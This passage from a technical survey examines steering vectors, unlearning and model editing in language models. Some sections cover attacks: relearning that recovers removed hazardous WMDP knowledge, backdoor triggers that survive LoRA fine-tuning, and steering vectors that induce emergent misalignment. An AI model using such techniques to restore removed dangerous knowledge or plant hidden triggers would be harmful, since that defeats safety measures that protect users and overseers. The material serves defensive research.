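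Park, Choe and Veitch derive a different metric in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). In its last step, a language model scores each word by the inner product of the final activation with that word's output vector $\gamma$. The difference between the output vectors of "queen" and "king" therefore reads gender from the activation. They look for an inner product under which concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, are perpendicular. They assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are statistically independent. This leads to the causal inner product

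$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle=\gamma^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma'.$$

The assumption does not fully determine the scale of each concept, and the paper uses the simplest choice. With that choice, the steering vector for a reading direction $\bar\gamma$ is $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma$.

The causal inner product also whitens, but with the covariance of output vectors across the vocabulary instead of the covariance of activations. Haufe's formula multiplies a reading direction by the covariance of activations, while the causal inner product multiplies it by the inverse covariance of output vectors. In general, the two rules give the same direction for every concept only if one covariance is proportional to the inverse of the other. The derivation of the causal inner product also applies to the final layer, whereas most steering happens in the middle of the model. An experiment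 that whitens middle-layer activations therefore does not test the causal inner product.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between the discriminant and the mean difference, using a ridge term $\lambda$:

$$w_\lambda\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

A small $\lambda$ gives nearly full whitening, and a very large one recovers the mean-difference direction. In the two-axis example, setting $\lambda$ to the average variance of 50.5 gives the direction $(0.56,\,0.83)$.

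The ridge term is necessary because there are fewer texts than coordinates. Its effect depends on its size relative to the variance of the activations. The average variance per coordinate was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B-it. A ridge term of 1 would almost eliminate the whitening in Llama but leave all but the smallest eigenvalues of Gemma's covariance nearly unchanged. Comparing whitened vectors across these models with the same ridge term could therefore mean comparing two different methods.

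Sadeghi and Becker measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment in Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.5-9B, and how strongly it steered the model. They compared steering effects at an equal side effect, defined as the average change in the model's next-word predictions after neutral sentences. This kept a direction from scoring higher merely because it disturbed the model more, at least on neutral text.

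In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering differed from the best direction for detection and was closer to the mean difference. A repeat of the comparison at ten depths used a weaker criterion that allowed ties: the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probes in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and depth. This is direct evidence against using the most accurate probe as a steering vector.

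For sentiment, a partially whitened direction steered 27 to 56 percent more strongly than the mean difference. But the gain shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched, and it also depended on the layer and on how the vector was applied. Whitening therefore has no reliable benefit here, even with side effects held equal.

Probes also transferred between models better than steering vectors. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text, then used the forward map to transfer steering vectors and the transpose of the reverse map to transfer probes. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the target model's above-chance performance. The mean-difference steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 pairs of models, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive under the preset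 thresholds.

### Removing variation shared with other concepts

Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) uses covariance to clean up the mean difference without inverting a matrix. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start with activations for several concepts and take the difference $\delta_t$ between the target concept's average and the average of all the concept averages. For each concept $c$, the matrix $S_c$ describes how its activations spread around that common center. They then compute

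$$A_t=S_t-r\,\bar S,$$

where $\bar S$ is the average of the other concepts' matrices and $r$ is a weight. The steering vector is the projection of $\delta_t$ onto the $k$ leading eigenvectors of $A_t$. This keeps directions in which the target spreads more than the others do.

The weight $r$ determines whether the method resembles whitening. In the two-axis example, both classes have the same matrix $S$, so $A_t=(1-r)S$. With $k=1$, the method selects the low-variance direction when $r>1$, which gives nearly the same vector as the discriminant, and the high-variance direction when $r<1$. The outcome is less clear with more concepts, but the tuned weights fell on both sides of 1, ranging from 0 to 300. For three of seven emotions on Llama, the tuned weight was zero, which penalizes nothing and keeps the target's own high-variance directions.

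Xenos and colleagues compared CCS with six other steering methods on three models and four kinds of task, and CCS scored highest in all 12 settings. It still scored highest in 11 with $k$ fixed at 32, and in 10 with $r$ also fixed at 1, so tuning explains only a small part of its success. The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B. AxBench, a benchmark of steering toward varied concepts, uses a scale from 0 to 2, and the other columns use a scale from 0 to 100.

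| Method | Truthfulness | AxBench | Personality | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.5 | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 71.9 | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Difference of means | 84.8 | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Best of the six other methods | 85.7 | 0.53 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS, fixed settings | 89.3 | 0.70 | 76.5 | 88.7 |
| CCS, tuned | 92.2 | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

On AxBench, a short instruction in the prompt still worked better than any steering method. In an ablation on the same benchmark, projection raised the score of the ordinary mean difference by 0.28 to 0.36 points, so the improvement does not come only from using a different center. The six competitors did not include the whitened discriminant, so the experiment does not show whether CCS is better than whitening.

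Xenos and colleagues tested why projection helps by introducing a confounder. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built a balanced dataset with the natural mix of topics and an imbalanced one of the same size, in which about 90 percent of the examples came from one group of topics. The imbalance lowered the unprojected vector's score by 46 percent, from 0.565 to 0.306. CCS scored 0.543 on the imbalanced data, which was 88 percent of its score on the balanced data. Removing the known topic direction from the unprojected vector raised its score to 0.583.

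As expected, the unprojected vector had a much higher cosine similarity with the topic direction (0.85) than the CCS vector did (0.07). At a cosine of 0.85, the part of the vector orthogonal to the topic direction has only 53 percent of the vector's length. Because the method scales every vector to the same length before use, the topic component adds unwanted content and also leaves less of the concept in the vector.

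This experiment shows an effect of confounded data rather than conditioning, because the two datasets differed in their mix of topics. Variance may have magnified the effect, as in the sports and cooking example, but the experiment did not vary the variance separately. A test of conditioning would keep the imbalance fixed and compare nuisance features with different amounts of variance. If uneven variance matters, the same imbalance should cause a larger error along a high-variance direction.

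### When individual examples disagree

A mean difference can also be a poor summary of the examples behind it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's behavior and personality. Each vector was the average of 250 activation differences between an answer that matched the behavior and one that didn't. Steering moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 percent across datasets.

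Braun measured directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and their mean. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. The measure needs only the data used to build the vector, so researchers can use it to identify likely failures before steering the model.

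Disagreement among the differences also shortens the steering vector. The differences $(2,\,1)$ and $(-2,\,1)$ each have length 2.24, but their average $(0,\,1)$ has length 1 because the first components cancel. If all the individual differences have the same length, the length of their average is that length times the directional agreement, so an agreement of 0.2 gives a vector a fifth as long as the individual differences.

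This cancellation confounds the correlation between agreement and effect size, because Braun added the vectors without scaling them to a common length. The steerable datasets also tended to have larger individual differences, which lengthened their vectors further. The share of questions on which steering backfires is better evidence about direction, because changing the length of a small steering vector changes the size of its effect but usually not its sign. To control for length, one could give all 36 vectors the same length and check whether agreement still predicts effect size.

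Another result from the thesis suggests that agreement among the individual differences accompanies successful steering more than it causes it. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the differences agree more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better overall. Vectors built from different kinds of prompts for the same behavior had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Some behaviors may be hard to steer by adding a constant vector, no matter how it is computed.

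Directional agreement depends roughly on the length of the mean difference relative to the total variance of the individual differences, so it doesn't measure conditioning either. For example, variances of 200 and 2 give about the same agreement as two variances of 101, although the first pair has a condition number of 100 and the second has 1.

Braun also found that steering works better when the two classes overlap less along the mean difference. Along the discriminant, even the less steerable datasets separated completely. However, the fit used 1,000 activations with 4,096 coordinates each, and with fewer points than coordinates, some direction almost always separates any two groups perfectly. We therefore learn little about a whitened direction from how well it separates the data used to fit it.

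### The rank of a steering vector

A single added vector always has rank one as an intervention, but researchers can build it from one or several components. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) computed the average change in activations caused by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on a narrow task, then added it to the original model's activations to see whether unwanted behavior spread to other tasks. They also projected this vector onto a few components and rescaled the result to the full vector's length. The table gives the share of responses that were coherent and showed the unwanted behavior.

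| Number of components | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses | 0% | 3.8% | 7.0% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 33.6% |

Since the vectors all had the same length, the differences must come from direction. One component was not enough, and the effect stopped growing at about ten. Cao, Lou and colleagues conclude that the vector has an approximately low-rank structure, but ten components gave only 40 percent of the full vector's effect in this table. The main experiment reports a score of 23.3 percent for the full vector with the same listed strength and layers, so the true share may be closer to 60 percent. The score of zero for one component is hard to interpret, because a vector that made the responses incoherent would get the same score as one that had no effect.

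*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) reports a trade-off on Gemma-2-9B-IT for interventions that remove a subspace instead of adding a vector. Removing two directions per category had a stronger intended effect than removing one, but removing three increased the effects on other categories. Removing more directions also removes more of the activation, so the extra side effects could come from the size of the intervention as well as from which directions it removes.

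### Steering strength and loss of fluency

Two steering vectors of equal length can shift an activation by very different amounts relative to its natural variation. In the two-axis example, a shift of 4 is 0.4 standard deviations along the first axis and 4 along the second. At that length, the whitened discriminant moves an activation 4 standard deviations, as measured by $\sqrt{s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s}$, and the mean difference moves it only 1.8. Comparing them at equal length therefore means steering more than twice as strongly with the discriminant, by this measure.

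Many methods set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. This corrects for differences in activation length between layers and models, but not for differences in variance between directions within a layer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) takes variance into account by choosing, at each token, the largest strength that keeps the activation within the usual range for the target concept. It measures this range by the distance from the concept's average activation, scaled by the covariance.

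Steering too strongly makes the text incoherent, which can look like a weaker steering effect. When Cao, Lou and colleagues applied their vector at layers 0 to 15, the share of coherent responses with the unwanted behavior rose from 0.3 percent at strength 1 to 37.4 percent at strength 2.5, then fell to zero at strength 5. The average coherence score fell from 94 out of 100 at strength 1 to 4 at strength 5, so the zero reflects incoherent text rather than a useful reduction in the behavior.

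The number of layers matters in the same way. At strength 3, the vector produced the behavior in 33.6 percent of responses when applied at layers 22 to 25, but in only 0.3 percent when applied at layers 24 and 25. The paper takes this as a sign that later layers do not produce the behavior, but the vector was also applied at half as many layers. Comparing layers 22 to 25 with layers 21 to 24, where the share was 14.4 percent, is fairer because both sets contain four layers. This comparison suggests that location matters, although the vectors at different layers may still differ in length.

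Part of CCS's advantage comes from allowing a greater loss of fluency. Without a quality requirement, it improved AxBench scores by 404 percent over the unsteered models, compared with 198 percent for the next-best method. When Xenos and colleagues required ratings of at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and relevance, the improvements were 184 and 138 percent. With a minimum of 1.6, they were 91 and 87 percent, and only 11 of the 50 concepts remained. Human raters also found that CCS expressed the concepts more strongly but was somewhat less fluent and relevant than some other methods.

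In longer conversations the damage can build up, because each reply becomes part of the input for the next. Over 20 turns on Qwen3-8B, the share of fluent replies fell from 65 to 13 percent with the plain mean difference and from 98 to 83 percent with CCS. The plain mean difference often led to repetition loops. With an instruction in the prompt instead of steering, every reply stayed fluent, but the share that expressed the concept fell from 91 to 71 percent.

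## Activation spectra and unlearning

Unlearning should remove knowledge from the weights permanently, whereas a steering vector acts only while it is being added. Permanence matters most for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them. After unlearning, a model has often lost abilities it should have kept, and a short round of fine-tuning, even on other facts, brings the removed knowledge back. Researchers use such relearning to measure how robust the removal is. Both failures can result from the spectrum of the activations.

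### How shared inputs cause both failures

An unlearning step changes a matrix by a sum of errors times keys, $\eta\sum_t e_tk_t^\top$, so it affects every input that resembles the keys of the forgotten text. Suppose the fact to forget has the key $(10,\,1,\,0)$ and a fact to keep has the key $(10,\,0,\,1)$. The first coordinate represents what nearly all text has in common, and each of the other two is specific to one fact. An update built from the first key changes the output for the second key $100/101$, or about 99 percent, as much as it changes the output for the first.

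The same calculation applies to recovery. If someone later trains the model to get the second fact right again, 99 percent of the correction also reaches the first, so the removed fact returns even though nobody trained on it. This can also happen during unlearning, when training on text the model should retain undoes progress on text it should forget.

Differences between the errors reduce this overlap. For two single-token updates, the cosine similarity is the cosine between the keys times the cosine between the errors. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured the similarity between updates in Llama-3.2-1B. The update that unlearns "The capital of France is Paris" was more similar to the one for the English sentence about Madrid and Spain (0.84) than to those for the same fact about France in German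 (0.54) or Russian (0.16). Its similarity to updates for facts about other subjects, such as what salt contains, was around 0.1.

### Removing what the facts have in common

CIR deletes the shared part before computing the update. It removes from every key the mean of the keys and their leading principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance around the mean. It does the same to the errors, then multiplies the remaining parts of the keys and errors to get the update. In the example, the key of the first fact becomes $(0,\,1,\,0)$ and the update no longer affects the second fact. However, the weights must change more, since the read vector must be ten times as long to have the same effect on the first fact.

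Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the keys and 36 from the errors, though any number from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They had first tried to protect individual weights. But in a product of errors and keys, the damage occurs along whole rows and columns, and removing those rows and columns lowered the ratio of unwanted to wanted forgetting from 33 to 5 percent.

Like CIR, ROME and AlphaEdit avoid reading from heavily used directions. Unlike them, CIR also filters the write side, and it estimates the components on the forget set (the text whose content the model should lose) instead of on ordinary text. CIR therefore treats whatever the dangerous facts share with one another as irrelevant and leaves it in the model.

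For their main tests, Sondej and Yang unlearned facts behind WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, from Llama-3.1-8B. Their attack, which follows a 2024 design by Deeb and Roger, fine-tunes the model on 80 percent of the facts and tests it on the other 20 percent. They stopped CIR once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent, but let competing methods raise it by 3 percent. After the attack, CIR's reduction in accuracy on the biology questions was still 80 times as large as the best competitor's. Accuracy can fall by only around 40 points before it reaches chance, so the competitor must have lowered it by about half a point, and the ratio mainly reflects how small that reduction was.

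The choice of layers to train made almost no difference unless the update avoided the shared directions. With the Circuit Breakers loss from earlier work and no filter, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after the attack was between 55 and 57 percent for all five layer ranges tested. With CIR, which avoids those directions, accuracy ranged from 44 to 53 percent, and layers 6 to 12 did best.

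Sondej and Yang also report that forgetting survives the attack only if it happens before the loss on retained text has risen by 0.1 percent. In 50 runs, the attack never raised accuracy above its level at that point. However, they found the threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held. In a later experiment with a dataset of historical dates, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 10 percent, yet the attack recovered only two points of accuracy, so the pattern is not a general rule.

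### Why changes in dominant directions are recovered first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, following individual directions through unlearning and relearning. They computed the principal components of the feed-forward outputs in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlearning changed the outputs mostly along the leading components. Relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of those changes, but much less of the change along the minor components. The pattern held for several unlearning losses, for full fine-tuning, and for LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64.

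A simple model of relearning accounts for the difference. Suppose the original weights were at a minimum of the loss on the attacker's text. Near that minimum, gradient descent shrinks a displacement of the weights in proportion to the curvature of the loss in that direction. For a change that reads along one eigenvector of the key covariance and writes along one eigenvector of the error covariance, the curvature is approximately the product $\alpha_i\beta_j$ of the two eigenvalues. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the share of the change that remains is

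$$(1-\eta\,\alpha_i\beta_j)^T.$$

After 50 steps with $\eta=0.1$, a direction of curvature 1 keeps 0.5 percent of its change, while a direction of curvature 0.01 keeps 95 percent. Xiao and colleagues also state a similar theorem for output variance, but they infer the speed of recovery from the average squared gradient, and large gradients need not point back toward the original model.

Gradient descent on an ill-conditioned problem is known to progress slowly along low-curvature directions. Here that slowness helps the defender, but it depends on the attacker's optimizer. An optimizer that rescales the directions to equal curvature would recover both changes at the same rate.

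Xiao and colleagues give a second explanation that does not have this weakness. They argue that minor components mostly encode what is peculiar to each example, so training on other facts may provide no information about the missing ones. They also tested a stronger attacker, who uses the original model to train the unlearned one to match its activations on 80 percent of the forget set. With their own unlearning method, accuracy on the remaining cybersecurity questions rose only from 25.8 to 28.7 percent. This fits the second explanation, although ordinary training would again be slow to restore minor components, because they also contribute little to a squared error on activations.

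### Minor Component Unlearning

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), changes the loss. Let $P$ remove the mean direction and the leading principal components from an output. The loss called MLP Breaking, which Sondej and Yang introduced, pushes each feed-forward output $h$ to be perpendicular to its original value $h_o$. With MCU, it becomes

$$\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{Ph\cdot Ph_o}{\|Ph_o\|^2}\right),$$

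so only the minor parts have to become perpendicular. The table shows accuracy on WMDP before and after the attack for Llama-3.1-8B, where guessing scores 25 percent. SAM (sharpness-aware minimization) is an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss.

| Method | Cybersecurity, before | Cybersecurity, after | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
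| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2 | 28.5 | 25.9 | 31.4 |

CIR accounted for most of the improvement. MCU alone barely helped, probably because it restricts what the update writes but leaves the keys it reads as skewed as before. Combining it with CIR worked better and left general knowledge nearly intact (64.7 percent on MMLU, compared with 65.1 for the original model). On cybersecurity, however, CIR with SAM was even more robust.

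The runs with CIR alone ended below chance, which means the models still had some information about the right answers and avoided them. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared checkpoints with nearly equal accuracy before the attack. Adding MCU lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9 to 32.6 percent on cybersecurity and from 29.6 to 25.4 percent on biology. However, the MCU checkpoints had trained longer, for 208 and 231 steps compared with 96 and 154.

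To test whether it matters which directions are removed, they replaced $P$ with projections that removed the same number of middle components or random directions. Accuracy after the attack was then about the same as with CIR alone: 36.9 and 37.6 percent on cybersecurity, and 29.3 and 29.7 percent on biology. These controls match the rank of what is removed but not its energy. Thirty-two random directions out of 4,096 contain less than 1 percent of the outputs' energy on average, while the top 32 components contain most of it.

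The biology results are noisy because the test set is a fifth of 144 questions, or at most 29, so one question changes the score by about three percentage points. Removing only the mean and one component gave 36.7 percent after the attack, which is worse than no projection, but removing four directions in total gave 24.3 percent.

It is also unclear why adding MCU to CIR helps. At a module's own output, the gradient of MLP Breaking is proportional to the original output, so CIR's filter on the errors should already remove many of the same directions. One possibility is that the loss stops changing the model at a different point with MCU than without it. Without MCU, the minor parts of the output have to compensate for a large dominant part that CIR mostly prevents from changing.

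### Evening out the update

An optimizer can also reduce the weight of an update's dominant directions without removing any direction. *Spectral Unlearning* by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) replaces the gradient $G=U\Sigma V^\top$ with $UV^\top$, which keeps the singular directions and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. If $G$ has singular values 10 and 0.1, the weaker direction's share of the squared norm rises from 0.01 percent to 50 percent.

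An exact decomposition at every step would take too long, so Choi and colleagues use approximations. Muon rescales the gradient to get a matrix $X$, then repeatedly replaces $X$ with $\tfrac32X-\tfrac12XX^\top X$. Five repetitions raise a singular value of 0.1 to 0.66, but one of 0.001 only to 0.008, so very weak directions stay weak. SOAP runs an Adam-style optimizer in coordinates estimated from the gradient's covariance. The usual optimizers, AdamW and Sophia, scale each weight's update separately.

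The comparison uses TOFU, a benchmark in which models forget invented authors. Its combined score is the harmonic mean of scores for forgetting, privacy and remaining utility. The next table averages this score over Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and over forget sets of 5 and 10 percent. Models trained without the forget set average 0.73.

| Unlearning loss | AdamW | Sophia | Muon | SOAP |
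|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on retained text. NPO does the same with a bounded forget loss, and RMU pushes the hidden states for the forget set toward a random vector.

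SOAP beat Sophia in all twelve combinations of loss, model and forget set, while Muon beat it in six and lost in four. Choi and colleagues attribute SOAP's lead to its more accurate estimate of the gradient's covariance. This suggests that accounting for correlations between weights matters more than making singular values equal, since Muon approximates $UV^\top$ most directly and should have done best if equal singular values explained the improvement.

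SOAP's advantage over AdamW was larger on some other tests. With gradient difference on Zephyr-7B, both optimizers brought WMDP accuracy close to chance, but MMLU accuracy fell from 58.8 percent to 50.8 percent with SOAP and to 45.3 percent with AdamW. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with RMU to forget famous people, it kept 58.8 percent accuracy on closely related knowledge with SOAP and 45.6 percent with AdamW. SOAP also removed slightly more of the targeted knowledge. With gradient difference on the same task, SOAP preserved more of the related knowledge but removed less of the targeted knowledge.

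The matrix-based optimizers also worked over a wider range of learning rates, probably because the spectral norm of their step, $\eta UV^\top$, always equals the learning rate $\eta$. Without its running averages, AdamW instead changes every weight by $\eta$, up or down. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the spectral norm of this change is about $128\eta$ if the signs look random, but $4{,}096\eta$ if they follow a rank-one pattern. A gradient dominated by one shared direction is close to the second case, so the same AdamW learning rate can be safe for one unlearning task and destructive for another.

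In a relearning test, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on a tenth of the forget set. With all three losses, the forgotten text was harder to extract afterward from the SOAP models than from the AdamW models.

Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, recommend the opposite and keep only the strongest singular components of the gradient. Their gradient is the sum of a forgetting part $G_f$ and a retaining part $G_r$. If both parts are large along some direction but their sum is small, they nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 5 and −4.9 sum to 0.1, and any step in that direction helps one goal about as much as it hurts the other.

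Plain gradient descent takes only a tiny step along the weak components, so it does little harm there. Muon equalizes the singular values, which would make that step full-sized, so the argument is a more serious objection to Muon than to ordinary training. On language models, dropping weak components helped only slightly, with an average gain of 0.0125 on TOFU.

Bai and colleagues' advice may be compatible with CIR. If forgetting and retaining pull in opposite directions on the features that all text shares, those features can dominate $G_f$ but be weak in $G_f+G_r$. Dropping the weak components of the sum could then remove the same directions that CIR removes from the forgetting update.

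### Repairing damage afterward

Spectral Unforgetting deletes the weak singular components of a fine-tuning update. When Abro and Tahir applied it to one feed-forward matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, only 30 of the update's 3,072 singular values exceeded the cutoff. The others closely followed the distribution that random matrix theory predicts for pure noise.

The repair restored lost accuracy and some of the safety training that fine-tuning had weakened. After training on a set of pronoun puzzles, the Llama model refused 75.5 percent of harmful requests, down from 88 percent, and the repair brought this back to 84 percent. Qwen3.5-4B became overcautious after training on question answering. It failed to comply fully with 15.6 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 2.8 percent, and the repair reduced this to 4 percent. These safety tests did not include a control that shrinks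 the whole update.

Applying the same filter to an unlearned model could undo the unlearning. The cutoff lies well above the median singular value, so if an optimizer like Muon left all the singular values of the total update equal, the filter would delete them all and restore the original weights. An update from CIR might survive, because it can be concentrated in a few of the update's singular directions while acting only on minor directions of the activations. Abro and Tahir warn that the method deletes useful changes that are spread over many weak components.

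### Backdoors that clean training leaves in place

Fine-tuning often changes a model too little to remove a backdoor, unlike the earlier cases, where the main danger was changing too much. A backdoor is a planted association that makes a model give the attacker's answer whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a rare character sequence. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) examined whether fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors from three older models: BERT-large, RoBERTa-large and the original LLaMA of 2023. The next table shows the percentage of the time that the trigger still worked on movie reviews. The first number in each cell is for a two-letter trigger and the second is for a whole sentence.

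| Model | LoRA | PiSSA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 / 100 | 43 / 100 | 78 / 68 | 7 / 10 |
| RoBERTa | 100 / 87 | 85 / 97 | 14 / 9 | 6 / 17 |
| LLaMA | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 34 / 14 | 2 / 12 |

Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's failure to both the size and the direction of its updates. The largest singular value of the LoRA update was far below that of the original matrix in every layer of BERT and RoBERTa they measured. The update's leading direction also overlapped slightly with the dominant directions of the original matrix, which may include some that respond to the trigger. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, they argue that the backdoor must stop working once the update's scale $s$ satisfies

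$$s>\frac{\sigma_1(W)}{\rho\,\sigma_1(\Delta W)},$$

where $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the update favors the right answer even when the trigger is present. (Their version has another factor for the backdoor's strength, but the proof needs an upper limit on that strength and they assume a lower one. Setting the factor to its maximum of 1, as here, makes the proof valid.) If the singular values are 10 and 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.5, a scale above 40 is enough.

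They tested this by rescaling a trained LoRA update on LLaMA. The trigger kept working at small and moderate scales and failed abruptly at larger ones, which is consistent with the formula. At a scale of 128, accuracy on clean reviews also fell. Rescaling doesn't change the update's direction, so this is good evidence that its size matters.

A small update could still remove a backdoor if it were aimed at the trigger. Let $W$ be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and let the backdoor use only the second coordinate. An update of norm 1 then erases the backdoor, although the largest singular value of $W$ is 10. Clean training doesn't find this update because a gradient step changes how $W$ acts on the trigger's component only to the extent that this component overlaps with the keys of the training text. The keys of clean text contain almost nothing of the trigger, so clean training has to outweigh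 the backdoor instead of erasing it.

This may be the same mechanism that protects MCU from relearning. Fine-tuning is slow to change anything in directions that its training text hardly uses, and this protects a planted backdoor as much as a deliberate deletion.

However, LoRA updates are not always small, as in Xie and Alanwar's Mistral adapters, so the backdoor results may partly reflect training settings such as the learning rate. PiSSA, which starts from the dominant directions, does not solve the problem either. Full fine-tuning also left every backdoor almost intact when the task was judging whether sentences are grammatical.

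Luong and Chen's remedy, RoRA, randomly drops some of the original weights during training and penalizes overlap with the original singular directions. After training, it scales up the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value equals that of the original matrix. The random dropping seems to contribute most. On LLaMA, it alone lowered the success rate of the sentence trigger from 100 to 13 percent, whereas the overlap penalty alone left it at 98 percent. The comparison with LoRA and full fine-tuning somewhat favors RoRA, because RoRA's scores are the best of several runs and the other scores come from an earlier paper.

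### When removal and preservation conflict

RoRA deliberately creates strong new directions, which resemble the intruder dimensions that contribute to forgetting in LoRA models. Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the task they trained on, so we don't know whether RoRA harms other abilities. CIR and MCU are designed to avoid such harm, but they can remove only what they can reach through the minor directions.

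An unlearning method that changes only the weights on minor coordinates can suppress an answer for one input but not for its paraphrases. Suppose a matrix produces an unwanted answer with strength $0.9x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is a heavily used coordinate and $x_2$ is a minor one. For the key $(10,\,1)$ the strength is 10. A method that may change only the second weight can bring this to zero by setting that weight to −9. But a paraphrase with the key $(10,\,0.5)$ still produces the answer with strength 4.5, and one with the key $(10,\,0)$ produces it with strength 9, because the first weight is unchanged. Setting the first weight to zero would remove most of the original strength, along with anything useful that depends on that weight.

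How often this happens depends on what the model should lose. An isolated fact may depend mainly on components that few other texts use, and the WMDP results suggest that filtered updates can reach many such facts. But Sondej and Yang acknowledge that the representations of a tendency such as deceptiveness are often common across the training text, so CIR would protect the components it should change. A backdoor with an unknown trigger uses a minor direction, but nobody knows which one.

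The relearning tests cannot establish how completely knowledge was removed, since they mostly measure whether ordinary fine-tuning on similar facts brings the answers back. Measuring accuracy on paraphrases and translations would help, because an answer that the edit only canceled should reappear there. Relearning with Muon or SOAP would also help, because it should recover minor directions faster than plain gradient descent if slow convergence keeps the knowledge hidden. Both measurements should use models that had forgotten equally much before the attack.

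## Does intervening at the located component work better?

Testing whether an intervention works better at the component a localization method picked requires trying the same intervention elsewhere too. If it works equally well elsewhere, its success at the located component is weak evidence about where the behavior comes from. Several groups have made this comparison for editing, steering and unlearning, and their results depend on how large the intervention was and what they measured afterward.

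### Editing the layer that causal tracing picks

Causal tracing measures an effect at each layer for each fact. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and MEMIT edits are known to work. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work best at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. Hase and colleagues tested this by editing the facts at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

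They also fitted linear regressions to predict an edit's efficacy and compared their $R^2$, the share of the variation in efficacy that each regression explains. One regression uses only the layer, so it predicts that layer's average efficacy for every fact. Another adds the fact's tracing effect at that layer, with a separate slope for each layer. The difference in $R^2$ between the two shows how much the tracing effect improves the prediction once the layer is known. The table gives some of the results in percent.

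| Task | Method | Tracing only | Layer only | Layer and tracing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact | ROME | 1.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 0.1 |
| Insert a false fact | Fine-tuning, five layers | 5.5 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
| Erase the fact | MEMIT | 1.9 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 0.0 |
| Restore the answer despite noise | Fine-tuning, five layers | 10.0 | 63.4 | 66.6 | 3.2 |

The largest gain among 20 combinations of task and method is 3.2 points. It comes from a task that Hase and colleagues designed to resemble tracing. In this task, they add noise to the subject and train the model to give the right answer anyway.

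These gains look small partly because the layer leaves little variation to explain. Suppose two edits at one layer score 0.9 and 1.0, and two at another score 0.1 and 0.2. The layer averages then account for 98.5 percent of the variation, and even a perfect predictor could add only 1.5 points. In GPT-J, ROME's average efficacy was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7 percent in the table mostly reflects failed edits at that one layer. Dividing each gain by the variation that the layer leaves unexplained corrects for this. Tracing then accounts for about 2 percent of the remainder with ROME and at most 9 percent in any of the 20 combinations. With ROME, the layer explained only 28 percent of the variation in generalization, which left more room for improvement, but tracing added just 2.4 points.

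The results were nearly the same for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This suggests that the results don't depend on facts being spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. The results also held on GPT-2 XL, on ZsRE and with a localization method that sets activations to zero.

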